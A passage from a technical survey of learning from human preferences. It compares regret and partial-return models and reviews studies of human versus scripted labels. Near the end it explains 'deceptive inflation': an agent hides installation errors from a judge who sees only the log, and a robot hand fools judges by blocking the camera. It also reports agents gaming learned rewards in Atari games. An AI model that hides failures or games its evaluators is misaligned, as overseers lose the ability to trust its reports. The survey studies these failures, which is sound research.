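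Partial return has no such guarantee. In a simplified version of a counterexample from Knox and colleagues, an agent can quit at once for −3 points or take a two-step route to the finish. If each step of the route gives −1, the route is better, with a total of −2. If each step gives −2, quitting is better, because the route totals −4. An oracle that compares the partial returns of single steps labels a route step as better than quitting in both cases, because −1 and −2 are both greater than −3. Labels based on regret change between the cases, because quitting has a regret of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the first step of the route has a regret of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Two-step segments would fix this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed segment length.

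If the judge made Bradley-Terry errors, the labels would distinguish the two cases, because a step on the route would beat quitting 88% of the time in the first and 73% in the second. But the errors would not reveal the unknown offset. In the corridor, adding 2 to every reward would leave the labels unchanged but make it best to avoid the goal forever.

Knox and colleagues also tested smaller datasets on 100 randomly generated grid tasks. Each model learned from labels it had generated itself, and the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size. Like the theorem, this result shows that judges who follow regret are useful, but not whether people judge this way.

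### How well regret fits people's answers

To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare segments of a delivery van's route on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 point per step on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, and could answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and dropped participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

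On held-out answers, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual answer. The regret model fits better than the partial return model, but neither predicts individual answers well.

A more direct test compares pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more (with a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which partial return can't explain.

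The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With about 18 to 90 labels, assuming regret produced near-optimal policies more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. The partial return results depended on a second round of pairs, which the researchers had collected specifically to improve them. Without those pairs, assuming partial return produced worse results than acting at random.

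This result comes from a single small task without randomness, and the participants had learned its exact rewards. The instructions also told them to maximise the van's financial outcome, which may have encouraged them to think beyond the end of each clip. But the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to spot from most positions, and regret fitted the preferences better even though people couldn't always tell which decision was best.

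### When an algorithm mistakes advantage for reward

Most algorithms assume that preference labels reflect partial return, even when people supply the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where those people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both put a sum of per-step numbers into the same formula, so the fitting procedure is identical. In that case, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, but the algorithm uses it as a reward.

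If the approximation is perfect, this mistake is harmless. In the corridor, the agent would receive 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. It would get its best total, 0, by walking straight to the goal. The same holds in any task, because the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less.

The mistake can even speed up learning, because the agent can tell immediately from each step's reward whether its action was right. The fitted advantage is a shaped reward of the kind described earlier, with $V^*$ as the score $\Phi$. On 100 grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the true reward. This may partly explain why methods that assume partial return work well with human labels. It can't explain their success with oracle labels, which follow partial return by construction.

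The unknown offset again causes the problem. Suppose the fitted numbers in the corridor are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Walking straight to the goal from three cells away earns 4.5. Walking back and forth earns 1 per round trip and can go on forever, so the agent never finishes.

The result depends on whether any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting state, has a positive total fitted advantage. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the fitted advantage as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest advantage in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

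Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since an offset doesn't change which action ranks highest. It also makes the reinforcement learning step unnecessary. Another option is to subtract the highest advantage in each state, but this could change the best policy if the judges actually followed partial return. A safer remedy is to extend segments that reach the end of the task with extra steps that give no reward. In tests, this moved the highest advantages closer to zero but not all the way.

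In language-model training, each response is a one-step segment, and developers usually ignore its effect on later turns of the conversation. Ignoring that effect is hard to justify if the reward model's score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, the judge has already accounted for later turns, so picking the highest-scoring response is correct. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations, so its success isn't evidence for either.

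### Objections and alternatives

Partial return is much easier to use than regret. A scripted teacher only has to add up rewards to compute partial return, but computing regret requires $V^*$ and therefore the best policy. Learning a reward from regret-based labels is harder still, because the best policy changes whenever the reward model does. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the task again after each change by estimating $V^*$ from a fixed set of policies prepared in advance. They tested this only on grid tasks whose rewards were weighted sums of known features.

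Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove this difficulty by learning a policy without a reward model. They use a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\alpha$ sets the value of variety. The policy's own log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the regret model. With $+$ for the preferred segment and $-$ for the other, the loss is

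$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left( \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t^-|s_t^-) \right)$$

Suppose a policy gives each step towards the goal a probability of 80% and each step away 10%. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discount, the two segments score 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.1² = 0.01. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is 0.64/0.65, or 98%. The offset problem disappears because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

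Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy given unlimited regret-based labels. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched methods that use reinforcement learning, trained 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of six tasks. But with limited data, many policies can fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the recordings. PreSA, the safety method from Gong and colleagues, builds on the same loss.

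A faster algorithm doesn't help if the judge has no idea what the best policy is. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, raise this objection and propose a model that asks less of the judge, who only has to guess how well the current policy will do next. Each segment's score is

$$W(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1} r_t + \gamma^{H-1}\, \hat{Q}(s_H, a_H)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the judge's estimate of what the policy will earn from the last step onwards. A judge who sees the agent approach the goal can expect it to continue, so this model also breaks the tie in the opening example.

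The score of a longer segment depends less on the guess. With a discount of 0.99, the guess's weight falls from 96% for 5 steps to 61% for 50. But a judge can watch fewer long segments in the same time, and the bound on the resulting sampling error grows about threefold. The score also doesn't correct for where a segment starts. Without discounting, and with a policy that otherwise walks straight to the goal, a segment that goes from two cells away from the goal to four scores −6, while one that goes from nine cells away to seven scores −9. The agent that moved away from the goal therefore gets the higher score. Assmus and colleagues used no human judges, so their results don't show whether people judge segments this way.

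People may also care about outcomes more than decisions. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a gamble that pays off only 10% of the time but happens to win two of its three comparisons with a safer action in a small example dataset. A reward model that assumes partial return then tends to credit the decision to gamble as well as the lucky result. Their method lets the reward for an action depend on what happened afterwards, then averages over the outcomes that usually follow that action in unlabelled recordings. Like Knox's group, they reject a plain sum of rewards, but they assume that people take luck into account.

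### Changing the judges to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, take the opposite approach and try to make people's answers fit the algorithm. Using the delivery task, they tested three changes:

- **Display:** they showed each segment's partial return or regret next to the clip.
- **Training:** they taught people to calculate one of the two and gave feedback on practice pairs. In a follow-up, people then judged a different task, set in space.
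- **Question:** they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. A follow-up added tunnels with random exits and, for the change in expected return, asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

The table gives the share of answers that matched an error-free version of the target model, from the paper's 2026 version.

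| Change | Target model | Control group | Influenced group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | +26.7 |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | +19.9 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | +21.8 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | +6.6 |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | +26.3 |
| Training, new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 |
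| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | +10.4 |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 |
| Question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | +1.6 |
| Question, random tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | −4.7 |

The control groups' preferences matched regret more often than partial return in all four experiments that measured both, which supports the 2022 finding. This also left less room to increase the match with regret. People who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second task found it harder to concentrate, which may explain why that training didn't carry over.

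The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had nine or ten. Their significance tests treat each answer as independent, although each person gave about 50, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the partial-return group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

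Showing people the true partial return or regret requires a known reward, so only the other two changes would work on a real task. Even with those changes, labels that match the chosen preference model more closely aren't necessarily better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could check the policies learned from the labels. Training people to use regret led to near-optimal policies more often. Training them to use partial return raised the labels' match with that model by 22 points, but the policies learned under it were comparatively poor. The data had too few pairs in which one run ended early, and such pairs are needed to fix the offset under partial return. Adding 50 of them with computed labels improved the results.

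People also disagreed with the partial-return rule more often, rating it 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret, on a scale where 7 means "always agreed". Someone who follows the partial-return rule has to call the two segments in the corridor a tie even if they can see that one agent is going the wrong way, so their answer fits the model better because it leaves out something they know.

Teaching people to calculate a known score also means that their labels add little to what a scripted teacher could supply. Changing the question avoids this because people still use their own judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could also collect answers based on both partial return and regret. In the lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

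## Human labels compared with reward-derived labels

An algorithm developed with a scripted teacher is useful in practice only if it also works with human labels. Experiments that used both kinds of label suggest that it usually does, though often less well. On some tasks, however, human labels produced better agents than the scripted teacher's labels, and on others they produced agents that failed where the scripted teacher's labels had worked.

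In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that people, unlike a scripted teacher, get tired, lose concentration, misunderstand the task and take time to answer. They still recommend synthetic labels for cheap, repeatable comparisons between methods, but not as the only test. They knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects labels in reinforcement learning.

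Three experiments trained agents on both kinds of label while the agents kept practising. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues ran the first two. The third and most detailed is by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*

| Study | Tasks | Human labels per task | Judges | Runs with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
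| Christiano and colleagues | 8 robot tasks, 7 Atari games | 700 (robots), 5,500 (Atari) | Contractors, and an author on two robot tasks | 1 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 Atari games | 3,400 or 6,800 | Contractors | 1 |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 3 tasks for a two-legged robot | 1,000, each the majority of 50 answers | 2,033 crowd workers | 10 |

Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from run to run, so small differences in the first two studies mean little.

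### Ahead on Ant and Enduro, behind on Q*bert

On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were generally as effective as 350 to 700 oracle labels, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, however, human labels worked significantly better than the oracle's. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The environment reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped the agent less.

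The contractors' instructions rank an upright robot above a fallen one regardless of speed, and use speed only to break ties. The reward adds the bonus for being upright to its other terms, so enough speed can make up for a fall. A program could also apply the contractors' rule, so the Ant result is better evidence for a well-chosen criterion than for human judgement.

On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of oracle labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, or an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a few situations. They didn't test these explanations separately. Pace did matter on one robot task, Hopper, where progress was irregular because a contractor departed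 from the usual schedule.

In Enduro, the driving game in which a random agent rarely passes a car, human labels led to a higher true reward than either the oracle's labels or ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposed explanation is that contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, while the score rises only when the agent drives well enough to earn points. This helped the agent explore, but later results suggest that the advantage depended on the learning algorithm. When Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on oracle labels, those using Christiano's algorithm scored 0, while those using DQN overcame the exploration problem and scored 1,400 with only 3,400 labels.

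An agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Q\*bert, a game in which the player changes the colour of tiles by jumping on them, although one trained on 5,500 oracle labels scored about 13,000. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to judge.

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game's score in Q\*bert. The reward model trained on human labels missed fine distinctions within a single clip, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps these errors mattered little, and the learned reward followed the score well. Their agents, which also learned from human demonstrations, did about as well with human labels as with the oracle's. So an agent can learn the game from human labels, at least if it starts with some skill.

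### Mistakes and misguided help

Ibarz and colleagues name four possible causes when an agent trained on preferences gets a low score:

1. The reward model doesn't fit the labels.
2. The agent doesn't manage to maximise the learned reward.
3. The judge makes mistakes.
4. The judge is applying a different reward from the game's score.

An agent trained on oracle labels can suffer from the first two problems, but the other two arise only with human labels. In most of the nine games, human and oracle labels did about equally well. Human labels did better only in BeamRider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Reward models trained on oracle labels mostly followed the score, so a general failure to fit labels can't explain the difference.

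The contractors' mistake rate was between 5% and 10%. Simulated errors at that rate did serious harm mainly in Montezuma's Revenge, so careless answers could plausibly explain part of the difference in results between human and reward-derived labels in that game, but they are a weak explanation for Breakout and Pong.

In Breakout and Pong, the judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent then sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. A judge who sees a 1.7-second clip can reward that hit without seeing the drop that led to it. The cycle of dropping the ball, restarting and hitting it is another case of the loop problem from the grid tasks.

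The instructions may have encouraged the error. The Breakout guide given to Christiano's contractors mentions hitting the ball before it mentions breaking blocks. Both Christiano's and Ibarz's contractors were told to judge only what they could see in the clip, and if Ibarz's contractors also received the game guides, they may have just followed them.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judges penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Sparse rewards make this worse. When rewards are sparse, many pairs of clips earn the same reward, and the oracle labels them as ties. A judge who marks down every death turns many of these ties into preferences for the clip in which the character survived, even if it did nothing, so the agent can satisfy almost all of these labels by standing still.

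The judges also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to head in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. They conclude that demonstrations are a more reliable way to guide exploration.

In these failures, people probably wanted what the score measures, unlike when they taught robots behaviours for which no reward existed. Someone who rewards a paddle for hitting the ball doesn't want it to miss on purpose, and someone who punishes deaths doesn't want a character that never moves. The labels were sensible judgements of single clips, but the reward learned from them was bad. An oracle avoids this particular mistake because it labels clips using the same reward that scores the whole game.

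The two conditions also differed in timing. The oracle labelled new clips after every 100,000 training steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. Errors in a human-trained reward model could therefore go uncorrected for twelve times as long. Ibarz and colleagues don't separate the effect of this delay from that of the labels themselves.

### Fifty judges for every pair

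Metcalf and colleagues reduced the role of individual mistakes by collecting 50 answers to each question. They trained Walker to stand, walk and run, using a method based on *PEBBLE*. Each experiment went as follows:

1. The robot explored for 10,000 steps without a task.
2. The algorithm chose 200 pairs of segments on which several reward models disagreed.
3. Fifty people judged each pair against a written description of the task, with the usual four answers to choose from. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs on which "cannot tell" won.
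4. The reward model trained on 100 of the labelled pairs, and the robot trained on the reward model for 20,000 steps.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeated until there had been ten rounds and 1,000 labels. The last round came at 190,000 steps, and the robot then trained to 500,000 steps without new labels.

Another set of agents learned from oracle labels on the same schedule. The scores below are normalised returns, so 1 means the labels were as good as the true reward.

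| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 steps | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 steps | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

While labels were still arriving, agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels performed nearly the same. Afterwards, the oracle-trained agents did better on all three tasks, with by far the largest gap on standing.

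#### The first round

The first round gives the cleanest comparison. The robots had not yet received any information about their tasks, so people and the oracle judged the same 200 pairs. In later rounds, each agent produced its own behaviour, so the two sources labelled different pairs. The researchers trained agents on the first round's labels alone, and also on the 100 pairs with the highest and the lowest agreement among the 50 judges.

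| First round | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with human labels, random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score with oracle labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Share of human labels that match the oracle's | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Score with human labels, highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Score with human labels, lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Human labels produced the best scores on all three tasks, although between a quarter and two-fifths of them differed from the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that two sources of labels can train equally good agents without agreeing on most details. Their main example is running, where the labels matched least and the scores were closest. But those scores are probably close because the agents had so little training. Even the agent with the true reward had barely begun to run, so almost any labels would bring an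 agent near its level.

The mismatches are too frequent to be mainly random mistakes by individual judges. If each of 50 judges independently chose the better segment only 60% of the time, their majority would still be right on about 92% of pairs. Other sources are more likely. The crowd sometimes called a pair equal, which always counts as a mismatch because the oracle never did so in this round. On many other pairs, the judges were almost evenly split. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 if everyone agrees, was only about 0.1.

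According to Metcalf and colleagues, the ties also explain why human labels did better. This fits the Equal teacher's advantage over the oracle in *B-Pref*, but the crowd study didn't test it directly. A direct test would require a third set of agents, trained on oracle labels with the same pairs marked as ties.

Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most lowered the score on standing and walking and made no clear difference on running. These pairs probably had obvious differences, so the reward model would soon have ranked them correctly anyway. Keeping the pairs with the lowest agreement gave worse results than keeping those with the highest on every task. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the two sets of 100 shared 27 pairs, and the true difference between high and low agreement may be larger.

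#### The late gap

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the oracle leads later on because people can't guide an agent well once its behaviour is close to the target, when the remaining differences are hard to see. Some of their measurements conflict with this explanation. Agreement among the judges rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 by the last round, which the researchers interpret elsewhere in the paper as a sign that judging had become easier. In the last two rounds, the human labels matched the oracle's less often on walking, as the explanation predicts, but slightly more often on standing, even though standing had the largest gap.

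The gap may have other explanations. It opened when labelling stopped, so it measures how well each reward model worked on 310,000 steps of unlabelled behaviour. Small errors in the reward model trained on human labels may have had no effect while new labels kept correcting it. Collecting labels until the end of training would test this.

The other explanation is that the score favours the oracle, because it comes from the same reward as the oracle's labels. People seem to have judged at least one task differently from how the formula scores it. The robot that learned to "walk" from human labels actually ran, with both feet off the ground at once, and the researchers say their walking and running behaviours may be swapped. They report no independent rating of how well the robots stood, so a score of 0.61 could mean that the robot stood poorly or that the people labelling had a different idea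 of standing from the one the formula rewards.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that scripted labels are good enough for developing methods and comparing their versions. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested one method, and a developer needs to know whether the method that performs best with scripted labels would also perform best with human labels.

### Does the same method win?

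Experiments on fixed recordings come closer to an answer, because several methods can learn from the same behaviour and labels. *Preference Transformer* (2023) introduced a reward model that uses a segment's history and can give some moments more weight than others. On some easy tasks, such as walking and running, the simpler methods in the comparison did better with scripted labels than with human ones. The paper warns that tests with scripted teachers can therefore be misleading, and calls for benchmarks designed around human preferences.

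The difference may arise because scripted labels depend only on summed reward, as the simpler reward models assume, while people may respond to one striking moment or to how the segment develops. Tests with scripted labels would then overstate how well those models work with human labels.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) compared DPPO, a method with no reward model, with two versions of the transformer method. DPPO trains a network to predict preferences, then trains the policy to choose actions closer to those in the preferred segment than to those in the other. The two transformer versions used the same reward model but trained the policy with different algorithms, IQL and CQL. Replacing human labels with scripted ones made little difference to the performance of DPPO and the IQL version, but the CQL version did far worse.

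DPPO had the best average with both human and scripted labels, but a developer who tested only with scripted labels would have underrated the CQL version. In these two experiments, the label source changed the size of the differences between methods more than their order.

The same study also shows how well a few hundred human labels can replace the true reward. The table gives average scores on three groups of tasks, including scores for the same two algorithms trained on the true reward.

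| Tasks | IQL, true reward | IQL, human labels | CQL, true reward | CQL, human labels | DPPO, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 82.7 | 67.8 | 85.1 | 62.2 | 78.8 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 52.6 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 25.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen chores | 54.7 | 44.1 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 51.0 |

On the pen task, DPPO with human labels beat both IQL and CQL with the true reward. The human labels probably don't explain this, because IQL did no better with them than with the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that IQL and CQL struggle to control a hand with 24 joints, and that DPPO avoids the problem by not estimating the value of actions.

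Larger collections of human labels now exist. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) combines an annotation platform, reusable crowdsourced datasets, and standard methods for learning from recordings. Agents trained on its human feedback can compete with agents trained on well-designed rewards. According to the paper, however, the experimental set-up and the number of annotators can change final performance considerably. Human labels therefore cover a range of conditions, and one scripted teacher can't represent them all.

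Good results on recordings can also be poor evidence of label quality. Shin et al. (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a trivial reward function can produce a good policy on many standard datasets. If the recordings mostly show competent behaviour, an algorithm that stays close to them will do well whatever the reward, so two label sources can look equivalent because neither affects the result.

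### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (June 2026), Yang, Hsu and colleagues compared the human labels that came with *Preference Transformer* with the environment reward. They used two sets of recordings from Adroit, a benchmark in which a robot hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of cases on pen-human, which contains human demonstrations, and in 55% on pen-cloned, which contains runs by a policy trained to imitate such demonstrations. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy and consider them the main limit on their method's performance on these tasks.

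Random error alone is a poor explanation for figures this high. If a judge tries to follow the reward but gives the wrong answer with probability ε, independently on each pair, the expected share of contradictions is ε. Even a judge who guesses every time reaches only 50% on average, so a higher expected share would require the judge to be wrong more often than chance.

Each dataset has only 100 labelled pairs, so chance could have pushed the figures above 50%. Labels chosen by a fair coin would contradict the reward on at least 55 of 100 pairs about 18% of the time, and on at least 60 about 3% of the time. Guessing is therefore hard to rule out for pen-cloned and unlikely, but possible, for pen-human. A judge who followed the reward but erred on 10%, or even 30%, of pairs would almost never produce either result.

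#### Ties in the count

Yang and colleagues don't say how they treated ties, which could account for much of the total. They describe the pen tasks' rewards as sparse, so many pairs of segments may have equal returns. If a person picks a winner in such a pair, the label adds a preference without contradicting the reward, but a program that only checks whether the two labels are identical would count it as a contradiction. It would do the same whenever a person answers "equal" and the returns differ.

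If a fraction $f$ of the pairs have equal returns and all of them count as contradictions, and the labels contradict the reward on a fraction $e$ of the remaining pairs, the reported total is

$$c = f + (1 - f)\,e$$

The table solves this for $e$.

| Pairs with equal returns | Real contradictions among the rest, pen-human | Real contradictions among the rest, pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 55% |
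| 20% | 50% | 44% |
| 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |

If half of the pairs had equal returns, the judges would have agreed with the reward on 80% to 90% of the rest, which is typical of human labels. If the researchers excluded ties, the contradictions are real, but they come from fewer than 100 pairs and the percentages are even less certain.

#### A different criterion

People may also have judged the segments by something other than their summed reward. Unlike random errors, a different criterion can produce any level of disagreement, up to 100%. Suppose the hand holds a pen that is already in position in one segment, and turns the pen most of the way to the target in another. The first may collect more reward, but a person who judges the quality of the decisions could well prefer the second. Regret would also predict that preference if the hand made fewer wasteful movements in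 the second segment. A preference for smooth or natural handling would have a similar effect.

A simpler possible explanation is a mix-up between label formats. An and colleagues write 0 when the first segment wins, while Yang and colleagues use 0 for a tie and 1 for a win by the first segment. Reading a file with the wrong convention could turn 40% disagreement into 60%. Neither paper shows that this happened, but it is easy to check.

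#### What the trained policies add

Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, and DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1 with the same labels. IQL with the true reward scored 53.8 and 51.3. These results are hard to reconcile with labels that are random or mostly wrong about what makes a good pen movement, since training on such labels should produce poor policies.

These scores don't prove that the labels are good. Both datasets consist of human demonstrations or imitations of them, and both methods draw on these directly. DPPO pulls the policy towards one of two recorded segments, so even a wrong label can make it copy competent handling of the pen. Yang and colleagues added an imitation term for the pen tasks after the standard version of their underlying model performed badly. A third method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4 with the same labels, which Yang and colleagues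 attribute to LiRE's need for segments that appear in several comparisons. Training each method on randomly shuffled labels would show how much its score depends on the human judgements.

As further support for the noise explanation, Yang and colleagues corrupted scripted labels on a four-legged robot and found that all the preference-based methods they compared got worse as the noise ratio approached 50%. That ratio may not be comparable with the Adroit figures, because the paper describes the corruption in one place as flipping labels and in another as replacing a strict preference with either its reverse or a tie. Under the second description, a ratio of 50% reverses only about a quarter of the strict labels, leaving twice as many correct labels as reversed ones. The experiment shows how random errors affect a robot's training, but it can't show that the disagreements on the pen tasks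 were random.

Asking several people to judge the same 100 pairs would help show whether their disagreement with the reward is noise. If they disagree with the reward but agree with one another, they share a criterion that the reward leaves out. If they also disagree with one another, the labels may be as noisy as Yang and colleagues suppose.

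## What human judges cannot see, and where they disagree

Averaging many judges' answers removes careless mistakes, but not mistakes that every judge makes for the same reason. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who label under the same conditions can acquire the same bias, which a check for agreement won't reveal. Averaging also doesn't help if a fact is hidden from every judge, or if the judges want different things. In all these cases, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when people answer carefully and sincerely.

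### Judges who see only part of what happened

OpenAI's 2017 post on learning from human preferences describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved into the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the human judges rewarded this. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges see depth, but gave no figures for how well this worked. The fix also requires someone to notice the trick and know what information the judges are missing.

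Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their judge sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, instead of the full sequence of states. The judge has a belief $B(\sigma \mid o)$ about how likely each possible sequence $\sigma$ is, and compares observations by the return they expect:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\sigma} B(\sigma \mid o)\, G(\sigma)$$

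An algorithm that assumes the judge saw everything then trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true return $G$.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then a second package, CUDA. It can run the second installation normally, which logs any error, or add a command that hides errors. If the log shows only the drivers, CUDA may have failed with its error hidden, or the agent may never have tried to install it. The table uses the returns from the paper's experiments, with a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, and assumes the judge thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

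| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the agent logged the error | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs correctly half the time, the average true return is 3.5 with normal logging and 3 with errors hidden. But the judge thinks hiding errors is worth 4.5, so the agent learns to hide them.

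A judge can also prefer an agent that hides an error to one that tries to fix it. Suppose the agent can attempt a repair after a failure, and the repair works 10% of the time. A successful repair is worth 11 and a failed one leaves the error in the log, so attempting it is worth −2.5 on average. This is much better than hiding the failure, which is truly worth −5, but the judge expects −2 from the short log and so prefers the hidden failure.

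A hidden failure looks better to the judge than a logged one if the judge puts the probability that a short log conceals a failure below $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the penalty for hiding. This threshold is about 83% with a penalty of 1 and 50% with a penalty of 5. In simulations, the trained agents changed their behaviour exactly where the formula predicts.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the best policy because it makes the judge overestimate its return by more than it overestimates the best policy's. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

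A very suspicious judge causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5, which looks better to the judge, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true return to avoid being underestimated. The paper proves that if each state always produces the same observation and labels are unlimited, any policy this training selects that is suboptimal in true return must show at least one of the two failures when compared with an optimal policy that the training would reject.

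The paper's remedy is to build the judge's beliefs into the reward model. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three. According to the paper, one of those three successes was luck, because the labels didn't fully determine the reward. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors, so the judge's labels could not distinguish the values of the two outcomes.

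The remedy assumes that the designer knows exactly what the judge believes after every possible observation. The experiments met this assumption because the judge was a program. If the labels would determine the returns when the beliefs are known exactly, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. For complex tasks, though, Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about the entire state. They suggest giving judges full information on some comparisons, or letting them question the agent, but tested neither.

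### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even a judge who sees the whole clip has to guess what the agent would do afterwards. The regret model assumes that the judge has the best possible behaviour in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces that behaviour with the policy the judge expects the agent to follow after training. Its formula differs only in measuring each action's advantage under that expected policy.

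Suppose a car can take a safe road worth 0 or a cliff road that ends in a difficult bend, where steering correctly scores 10 and a mistake scores −10. A judge who expects the trained car to steer correctly 90% of the time values the cliff road at 8 and prefers it. If the car manages only 40%, the cliff road is worth −2, and training on the judge's label teaches the car to take the worse road. A judge who is too pessimistic makes the opposite mistake, preferring the safe road when the car is capable enough to do better on the cliff road.

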